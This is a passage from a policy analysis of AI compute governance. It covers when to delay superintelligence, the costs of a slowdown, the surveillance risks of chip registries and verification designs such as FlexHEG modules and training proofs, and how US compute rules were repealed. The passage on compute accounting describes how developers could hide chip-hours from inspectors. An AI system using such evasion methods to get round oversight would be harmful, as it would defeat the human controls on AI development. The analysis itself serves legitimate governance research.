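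At a 97% risk, people would be exchanging 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400, and most would refuse even though the average is slightly higher. The 97% figure is therefore not a recommendation. Bostrom's later models account for this reluctance by giving extra years less value as a life gets longer. They also include the option of waiting while alignment research reduces the risk.

In these models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. If the initial risk is low, it is generally best not to wait at all. When the risk is higher, the length of the delay depends on how quickly research reduces it. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless, so the longest delays come in between. (If the risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, it is best never to build superintelligence.)

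Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. A government that used compute limits to slow development would be delaying at the wrong time.

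These conclusions leave out future generations. Bostrom had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well but set that analysis aside, and the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other factors are important too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* does consider humanity as a whole and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. It adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want superintelligence sooner. But in *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

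Carlsmith offers a rougher test that includes future generations. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough. The reduction needed ranges from about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival to about 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

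If the risk from misalignment is 40% and a year of research removes a twentieth of it, the gain is 2 percentage points, and a year's delay easily passes Carlsmith's test. If the risk is 2% and a year removes a tenth of it, the gain is only 0.2 points, which is enough to justify the delay for the sake of humanity's survival but not for the sake of people alive today. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a slowdown would probably pass, though perhaps not decades. He criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly it was falling. Eliminating a 1% risk would justify at most ten years of delay at the lower end of his test, and little more than one year if each year must remove 0.75 points.

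If alignment is easy, extra time removes almost no risk and the whole delay is a loss. By Carlsmith's figures, ten needless years would add 1 percentage point of existential risk, or 0.01L in the earlier formula, where L is the loss from human extinction. That formula left out false alarms, which are delays that turn out to be needless. The policy it showed to be insurance worth buying had an average value of 0.005L, assuming an 80% chance that alignment is easy. If the infrastructure had a 63% chance of causing a ten-year false alarm when alignment is easy, the expected loss would cancel that value. For someone who counts only people alive today, the ten years could mean losing 7.5% of those lives, and an 8% chance of a false alarm would be enough to cancel it.

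These figures are close to the worst case, because they assume that superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately and prevent every death. They also assume that people get no medical benefit from AI in the meantime. Under Plan A, AI would keep improving for years, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would roughly double every year. This slowdown would lose much less than a complete halt. But Bostrom cautions that new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world.

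### Do brakes make needless braking more likely?

A government that can slow AI development at short notice will probably be quicker to do it. Officials will be blamed if they let a dangerous system through, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a medical discovery had come a year earlier, so officials have a stronger incentive to slow development than to allow it. The same incentive makes it hard to end a slowdown, because the official who lifts it takes responsibility for whatever happens next.

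Governments can already act at short notice without this infrastructure, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. But a government that knows which site is causing concern can halt that site instead of the whole industry, so better information could make some needless slowdowns shorter or narrower.

Bostrom's models also suggest that repeated testing could prevent some needless delays. In one version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to deploy early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than a pause of fixed length, provided decision-makers act on the results. It would work less well if alignment were very hard and a dangerous system could pass the tests.

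A slowdown could also end by default. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, the Commerce Department could restrict foreign customers it linked to hacking, but the restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the department published a finding that it was still necessary. A similar rule for AI would make officials justify each additional year. MIRI's draft agreement is riskier in this respect because it keeps its restrictions until alignment researchers have had years of success. Carlsmith thinks such high standards can be a mistake even in an ideal world, since other dangers continue during the wait.

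A registry only records who has the chips, so it does little to make a false alarm more likely. That concern applies mainly to switches and to agreements that are hard to leave. Repealing the laws would end most of the ongoing burden, but it would not bring back the lives lost to an unnecessary delay.

| Cost | Size | Who bears it | Can repeal recover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark servers | From under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year | Government or chipmakers | Ends future spending |
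| Export-control staff and computer systems | About $2.4 million a year, plus $99 million | Taxpayers | Ends staff costs; the computers remain useful |
| Cloud customer checks | Up to $170 million a year for the 2024 proposal | Cloud companies and their customers | Ends future spending |
| Plan A's verification equipment | Single-digit billions, plus 0.1–1% of each new data centre | Governments and data-centre owners | Mostly not, once installed |
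| Lost sales and trust | No reliable estimate; probably small while chips are scarce | Chipmakers | Partly; some customers may not return |
| Political capital | Unknown | Supporters of the laws | No |
| False reassurance | Potentially very large if it hides a covert project | Everyone | Only if someone notices in time |
| Needless slowdown (a false alarm, not premium) | Each year, up to 0.75% of people alive and 0.1 percentage points of existential risk | Everyone, but especially the old and the sick | No; repeal only prevents further losses |

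## Surveillance risks and privacy-preserving designs

Any tool that shows a government who has AI chips also shows it something about what the people who own or rent them are doing. Critics fear that officials would collect more information than they need, and that a later government would use the same system for other purposes.

### What a regulator would learn

| Tool | What a regulator learns | About whom | How its use could widen |
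| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Companies, universities and agencies with data-centre chips | Officials could add cheaper chips or the names of tenants |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is, and whether it is online | The same owners | More landmark servers would give a more exact position |
| Reporting threshold | How large a training run was and how the model did in safety tests | A few dozen developers at most | Legislators could lower the threshold |
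| Cloud customer check | Who a tenant is, how they pay and how much they rent | Anyone who rents more than a set amount | Police or tax officials could ask for the records |
| Workload monitoring | Whether chips are training a model or, in the strictest versions, which code they are running | Developers and their customers | Officials could look for work they dislike for political reasons |

Only workload monitoring examines the computing itself. A registry can record that a university owns 500 chips without revealing anything about its research. Cloud checks can be similarly limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without opening the customer's data or code.

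How much a location check reveals depends on who does it. The Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not signed messages from a chip) or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An inspector in a data centre can see its layout, its security and sometimes whose equipment is in it, while a landmark server only measures how long a reply takes.

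Light monitoring can lead to closer monitoring. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 500 of them training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 475 training runs and 475 other jobs. Half of the flagged jobs aren't training runs, and the obvious way to rule them out is to look more closely at the customers' work.

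Monitoring can also widen without any bad intent. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a regulator must lower a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold about 64-fold in four years to keep monitoring the same abilities. At 40% utilisation, reaching the threshold in 100 days would then take about 46 H100s instead of 2,900, few enough that a university department or a small company might rent them. Ansari cites Puri's warning that metering strict enough to block attacks by very small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

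Officials could also add functions to equipment already in place. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act put off two measures that are more invasive, telemetry and throttling, until after a feasibility study. With telemetry, a chip regularly sends data about its own operation, while throttling slows the chip down. The study might lead Congress to reject both measures, but it would also keep them under consideration.

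### The critics' case

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made the engineering objection that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, because hackers and hostile states will look for any hidden way into a chip, whatever its original purpose. It also argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure, and compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

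The main precedent the company cites is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project after a backlash. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software could not read anything a chip was processing, and that companies could add it without changing the hardware. This is a good answer for location pings, but the Clipper Chip is a much closer precedent for a module that logs code or needs a government's permission to run.

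Nvidia says a kill switch would endanger products such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles. Many of these don't use the advanced data-centre chips that the Chip Security Act covers, and CSIS notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware. Nvidia also accepts monitoring software that the customer controls and has agreed to. Its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, no longer meets that standard for foreign companies that rent out its chips, because they must accept the software or give up the chips.

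Hoefer adds that tracking could make sensitive sites less safe, because a record of the location of every advanced chip would be valuable to a spy or an enemy planning an attack. He also expects honest companies to spend time and money on false alarms while smugglers find ways around the system.

Chinese officials suspect that American chips are already under remote control, or soon could be. On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use them to control devices or collect data. Ten days later the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and unnamed experts who said that remote shutdown technology was mature, but it did not describe a particular flaw, according to a translation in Geopolitechs'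 *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that anyone could use a backdoor to access or control its chips (Fortune, 2025).

Two weeks after the summons, Fortune (2025) relayed reports of the trackers hidden in suspicious shipments, which probably made Chinese officials more suspicious. China also has a commercial reason to encourage doubts about Nvidia, since it wants its companies to buy Huawei's chips. Whatever the motive, a government that thinks a rival has bugged its chips won't accept those chips' reports as evidence. An agreement would therefore need equipment that both sides had examined.

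Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects to treating AI compute as a separate category. In Ansari's summary, Mueller sees it as "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control over the world's distributed computing. This is a serious objection to any scheme that has to catch every small or scattered training run, but a much weaker one to a list of who owns chips that cost $40,000 each.

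Supporters of compute governance have themselves stressed its risks to civil liberties. Sastry and colleagues warned that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. Gomes quotes their prediction that people will try hardest to evade rules that severely affect their privacy or their access to chips. If they are right, an intrusive system may give regulators less information than a modest one, because its targets will move to foreign cloud companies or chips that nobody tracks.

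### Scott Alexander's reply

Writing in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander answered readers who had called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". He pointed out that the rules mostly apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

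Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Their manufacturers and pharmacies also have to register and pass inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. Alexander concedes that the system is extremely annoying for doctors and patients because of extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but people who have nothing to do with these medicines hardly notice it. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

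He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. This is a rough estimate. He writes in a footnote that his own estimate was a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted estimated the 20th to the 95th.

If anything, the comparison with medicines overstates the privacy risk of a chip registry, since the medicine database names individual patients and the registry would mostly name companies. The comparison doesn't help with Plan A's halt mechanism, because no government can remotely disable pills that a patient has already bought.

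Alexander also accuses critics of ignoring surveillance that already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration required sellers of certain AI chips to check their customers' identities and to certify the physical security of their customers' customers. Banks monitor ordinary purchases. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would reduce one kind of surveillance, because it calls for consumer AI services to keep no user data.

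He has a good case that the critics are inconsistent, but that doesn't make the existing monitoring harmless. His example of the January rules also partly supports the critics. By his account, hardly anyone noticed the rules, which suggests that a government can extend this kind of oversight without much public debate.

Besides heavier regulation of the chip industry, he concedes two other limits on freedom, the end of new open-weight models after 2030 and a possible tax on consumer hardware. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Nobody could secretly assemble that many today. But if production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might have to limit or tax consumer chips until manufacturers redesigned them so they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, production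 would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop and that governments could wait to see whether the tax was necessary. But under the proposal, rules written for data centres could still affect the price and design of laptops, which is the kind of widening critics predict.

### Designs that reveal less

Engineers have proposed several ways for a regulator to check a particular fact without seeing everything else.

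| Design | What it proves | What it hides | What people must trust | Can it stop a chip? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Its exact address and all of its work | The chip's secret key and the landmark servers | No |
| Confidential computing with attestation | A genuine chip ran a particular program | Data and weights, even from the machine's owner | The manufacturer, and whoever approved the program | Not by itself |
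| Training proof | A declared training run produced a given model | Code, data and weights, if the checking happens in a sealed data centre | The sealed data centre | No |
| Off-chip network tap | A cluster's traffic matches its declared work | The traffic, apart from samples that go to a secure facility | The taps and the secure facility | No, if it only copies traffic |
| FlexHEG module | The chip's work followed agreed rules | Everything except the answer | The module's design, manufacture and tamper protection | Yes, if the rules allow it |

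A location check can protect privacy because it doesn't need to be precise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects pings to locate a chip to within about 50 miles, an area of some 20,000 square kilometres, which is easily enough to tell whether the chip is in Malaysia or China. The fund adds that chip operators already record each chip's power use, which can reveal when a customer is training a model.

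The fund is also reassured that companies would hold the location data, but the bill text Rehman quotes would let the Commerce Department keep its own record too.

**Confidential computing** protects work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware with a valid signature and then signs a report on its own state. Two governments could agree on a safety test, run it on a model inside the sealed environment, and see only the result and the signed report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that they could also check whether the tested model was the one in public use by confirming that the code and weights matched.

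Ansari reports that trusted hardware on AI chips does not yet work across many chips at once, so it suits a small test better than a frontier training run. Researchers have also published attacks that weakened several kinds of trusted hardware, and its designers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable for a company that wants to keep its data private from a cloud provider, but it is a much bigger problem when a government has the chips in its own building and wants them to sign false reports.

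**Training proofs.** Training involves many random choices, so a record of it is hard to fake afterwards. Jia and colleagues proposed that the developer save the weights at intervals and record which data it used between saves. A verifier can then repeat any stretch of the training and check whether it produces the next saved copy. In Shavit's adaptation for regulators, the chip's firmware would save the copies and compute their hashes, and inspectors would examine the logs from a sample of chips.

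Suppose a training run is divided into 10,000 segments and the developer has faked 1% of them. If the verifier reruns 300 segments chosen at random, or 3% of the work, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer has faked only one segment, the chance is 3%. The verifier could do better by concentrating on segments where the weights changed unusually quickly, since a developer might have inserted weights from a secret run there.

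A zero-knowledge proof would show that the record was correct without revealing anything else, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale. Nobody has yet proved that the simpler methods are secure. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool these checks is one of the problems still to solve. A training proof also can't show that the developer did no other training.

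**Off-chip network taps.** Because a tap is a separate device, it can monitor a chip that neither side trusts. China could watch a cluster of American chips through taps that its own engineers had helped to inspect. In Cankaya and colleagues' hashing scheme, auditors ask for samples later, so the operator has to keep the original traffic for some time. That traffic may contain model weights and customers' data, which would attract thieves and possibly the local police. Baker and colleagues recommend strict vetting and limits on what taps can do. They also focus on very large uses of compute, which would leave smaller users unmonitored.

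Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a second processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that detects tampering. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design that Ansari describes, call this second processor a guarantee processor. It would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip and give the regulator a signed answer to an agreed question, such as how many operations the chip performed, whether the training used a particular dataset, or whether the chip did a forbidden kind of work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the module would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

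Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs so that anyone can examine how the module works. People would still need to know that the module in the data centre matched the published design, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem. No one has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

### An example: staying under a FLOP limit

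Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with 10,000 H100s wants to show that it obeyed the limit for 90 days without disclosing its code, data or weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and Baker and colleagues describe the basic method, called compute accounting. With invented numbers, it could work like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Running 10,000 chips for 90 days gives 21.6 million chip-hours.
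2. The developer logs every job, saves copies of the weights during training, and sends the inspectors a hash of each entry. The hashes don't reveal the work, but the developer can't change the log later without the inspectors noticing.
3. After 90 days, the developer declares one training run of 6×10²⁴ FLOP, which took 4.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. It also declares 17 million chip-hours of serving customers. That leaves 400,000 unexplained.
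4. The inspectors pick random pieces of the declared work. The developer sends the code, data and weights for those pieces to a sealed data centre that both sides trust. The data centre repeats the work and reports only whether the results match and how much computing they took.
5. The inspectors assume the worst about the unexplained time. If every one of those chip-hours had gone into the same training run at the H100's full 8-bit speed, it would have added about 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be 8.9×10²⁴, which is still under the limit.

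The inspectors learn how many chips the developer has, how it divides them between training and serving customers, and roughly how large its training run was, but not how the model works or what data it was trained on.

The margin is small, because the argument fails if the unexplained time exceeds about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6% of the total. It also fails if the developer exaggerates how long its work took. At 50% utilisation, the declared run would need only 3.4 million chip-hours. A developer that secretly reached that utilisation could hide more than 800,000 chip-hours, enough at full speed to double the size of the run. Inspectors would need to know the best utilisation achievable on each job, which Baker and colleagues list as another open problem.

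The sealed data centre may be the hardest part to arrange. Weights from near the end of a training run are almost as valuable as the finished model, so a leak would expose what the developer wanted to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

FlexHEG modules would make most of this unnecessary. Each would count its own chip's operations, and the developer would hand over a signed total. The inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

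### How soon the designs could be ready

Ansari's paper classifies 20 hardware-level mechanisms, of which 7 monitor computing, 6 verify claims about it and 7 enforce rules. It rates each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls are usable now. Chip registries and software location checks need some engineering. Operation counters on the chip, training proofs, FlexHEGs and hardware off-switches still need research and development. A system in which several governments must all sign before a training run can start is speculative.

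Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. Ansari places six of the 20 mechanisms at the core of treaty verification. On-chip counters, training proofs, FlexHEGs and off-switches are still at the research stage, while controls on the chip supply chain and physical inspections could begin immediately. The ratings are one researcher's judgment of the public literature, and secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

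The paper cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Rapid growth in AI compute could shorten the second stage. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, chips made in the first two years after a new design became standard would make up 89% of it. The older chips in the remaining 11% could still supply a very large covert project.

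Developers have made little visible progress on building the most ambitious designs. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet manufactured the leading FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack.

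The delay in developing verification technology also affects privacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. If two governments agreed on a slowdown next year, they would have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres, and perhaps on temporary access to code. The same agreement ten years later could be much less intrusive if someone had funded research on verification technology in the meantime.

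Ansari does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. A company will usually comply if cheating costs more than obeying. For a government, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as in nuclear inspections, since altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. A flaw that a state secretly inserted during manufacturing is more worrying because it would affect every chip in a production run.

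### Designs that inform and designs that stop

A power meter or a tap that only copies traffic cannot stop a chip, whatever a later government orders. Other designs are meant to stop chips. In one by Petrie, thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. If the allowance runs out before a new signed licence arrives, the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A RAND report that Ansari cites describes a gentler version, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

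Surveillance and control are separate dangers, because whoever stops a chip doesn't need to know what it is doing. Petrie's blocks could work without reporting anything about the chip's task, but whoever issued the licences could still shut down a newspaper's or a hospital's computers. A system of taps might reveal a great deal about a company's research without giving anyone the power to interrupt it. Even an off-switch that protects privacy perfectly therefore needs strict limits on who can use it.

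In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act deals only with tracking, but another law could require a kill switch.

The distinction between tools that only report on a chip and tools that can stop it is least secure in software. A program that only answers pings cannot disable a chip, but an update could add that ability. Whoever can sign the chip's firmware can change what it does, and an owner who refuses the update might fail the next location check. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

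### Could a government remove the protections?

Some protections would disappear if the law changed. If companies keep location data and report only suspicious cases, a later government can order them to hand over all the data. If the order were secret, the public might never find out. The government could also make location checks more precise by adding landmark servers.

Cryptography offers stronger protection, but a government may be able to give orders to the people who hold the keys. A trusted execution environment protects data as long as it runs only approved programs. If officials can compel the manufacturer to approve a different program, that program could copy the data before the chip encrypts it again. After the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, a similar order to a chip company is easy to imagine.

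Governments can make such orders harder to carry out by requiring several independent signatures for any change to a module's rules. A rival state would probably refuse to sign an update that helped the other side spy on its companies. As with a halt switch, it would have less reason to protect the other government's domestic political opponents. Open-source firmware gives citizens some protection, because outside experts who can compare the installed version with the published one may notice a change.

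The best protection against surveillance is not to collect or keep the information. If a location check records only that a chip was in an approved country, nobody can later extract its address from the record. If inspectors delete samples after each audit, a new government can start collecting data but can't examine earlier years. However, investigators who discover a covert project may want the deleted records to find out when it began. A reasonable compromise would be to keep hashes of the records, which are useless for spying but can be used to verify any originals that survive elsewhere.

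A government that wants to watch its citizens has better tools than compute monitoring. It can demand bank records or chatbot conversations, which reveal far more about people than the location of a data centre does. Compute monitoring would add more to its power over organisations, such as a university that trains models for critics of the government or a small cloud company with politically inconvenient customers.

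Controls built into chips would be the hardest to undo. A new legislature could have a database deleted and the landmark servers switched off within days, but it couldn't remove the off-switches from millions of chips. Those chips would stay in data centres for years, and whoever had the keys could still switch them off.

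## Political durability and the repeal of US compute rules

The compute rules the United States has tried so far had no off-switches or other hardware to enforce them, and three of the most ambitious are not in force today. This is some evidence about durability, the factor d that was assumed to be 0.5 in the earlier illustration.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies had to explain how they protected the training run and the weights from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold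 was 10²³ FLOP. Owners of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed, had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But the reporting duty existed only in the order, and a president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing a new one. President Trump did this on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the title of the revoking order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Three days later he signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months, and the reporting duty about a year.

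Commerce proposed a more permanent version of the reporting requirements in September 2024. Companies would have had to report large training runs and cluster purchases every quarter, or confirm that they had nothing to report, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. They would also have had to answer follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Commerce based the proposal mainly on the executive order and the Defense Production Act. It had not finalised the regulation when Trump revoked the order, and does not appear to have done so since.

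The government lost advance notice of large training runs. The state laws that now use the same threshold mostly require reports when a developer releases a model, and they have no lower threshold for biological models. The timing was also bad. The earliest model on Epoch AI's list with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, the month after the revocation. So the duty ended just as the first models known to exceed the threshold were arriving. (The government never published the reports it received, so outsiders can't judge how useful they were.)

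### The cloud rule that stayed a proposal

The 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies came from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order told the Commerce Department to propose the checks, which were meant to stop hackers from hiding behind rented servers. Biden's Commerce Department published the proposal three years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

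By then Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added a duty aimed at AI, which would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's message to Congress, published as *House Document 118-75*, justified the new cloud requirements by citing the national emergency over malicious hacking that Trump's 2021 order had also invoked. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the 2021 order could still have supported the identity checks.

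Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. A year later, Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* noted that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers.

Neither administration seems to have given a reason for leaving the rule unfinished, but business groups had opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly, burdensome and ineffective, and asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a cloud service could cover almost any website where users enter information. Commerce could have met that complaint with a narrower definition or a compute threshold, and it had almost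 nine months to do so before the change of president.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, suggests that both administrations may have deliberately held back from restricting cloud access. Washington can cut off China's access to American chips in the cloud only once, and doing it early might push Beijing to replace those chips sooner. American intelligence agencies may also learn something from Chinese companies that use American clouds. These reasons to postpone a ban don't justify going without customer records, which are useful in an emergency only if providers have already collected them.

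Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to buy. Identity checks might have caught this. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that the case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

### The AI diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule had a firmer legal form, as a regulation that the export-control agency BIS issued under a 2018 statute. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. With some exceptions, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It divided countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Close allies would have had largely free access, and China would have stayed shut out. Gayed (2026) writes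 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that more than 120 countries in between would have faced national caps on compute, and that American cloud companies would have faced limits on how much they could build abroad.

The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It would have been a large step for compute governance, because its broad licensing requirements would have given the US government a record of many of the large chip sales abroad and great power over its allies' access to chips.

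Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release and said officials would not enforce it. The department said it wanted the United States to "maintain global AI dominance". Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* adds that the administration thought the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

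The press release did not repeal the rule. Commerce "announced" a rescission in one version of the release and "initiated" one in another. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

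In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO decided that it was. Commerce argued that the press release only began the repeal process. The GAO replied that the order to stop enforcement was final, whatever happened to the repeal, and had suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone the rule covered. When the GAO issued its decision, a year after the press release, the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

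The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule was 22 months old and had never been enforced. The rescission ended the controls on model weights but kept a few other parts. Among these, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

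### Thresholds that have survived so far

Compute thresholds have lasted better in Europe and the American states, though opponents have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Overriding one takes an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a regulation from an agency that Congress has given that power. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order.

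Even if federal law overrode the state laws, some kind of threshold might remain, because a national reporting standard would have to define which developers must report. The draft federal bill that David Sacks criticised would set it at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure. But Congress could pass a weak standard mainly to get rid of the state laws.

In Europe, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those duties depend on what a system is used for. The compute threshold for general-purpose models was already in force when the amendment took effect.

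None of these laws has been in force for long. The EU's threshold has applied for 16 months, hardly longer than Executive Order 14110 lasted, and two of the three state laws have not yet taken effect. New York's law survived partly because it was weakened, with much lower fines.

### What makes a rule last

A statute is the most obvious protection against repeal. Anyone who wants to repeal California's threshold has to persuade the state legislature or Congress, whereas one signature ended the duty in Biden's order. But the diffusion rule also had the force of law, and Commerce stopped applying it with a press release. A rule's legal form protects its text much better than its enforcement. A rule can also fail because the agency responsible lacks the capacity to apply it. Tan notes that GAO assessments found BIS already stretched by its checks on hardware exports, and CSIS thinks the bureau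 lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through global supply chains.

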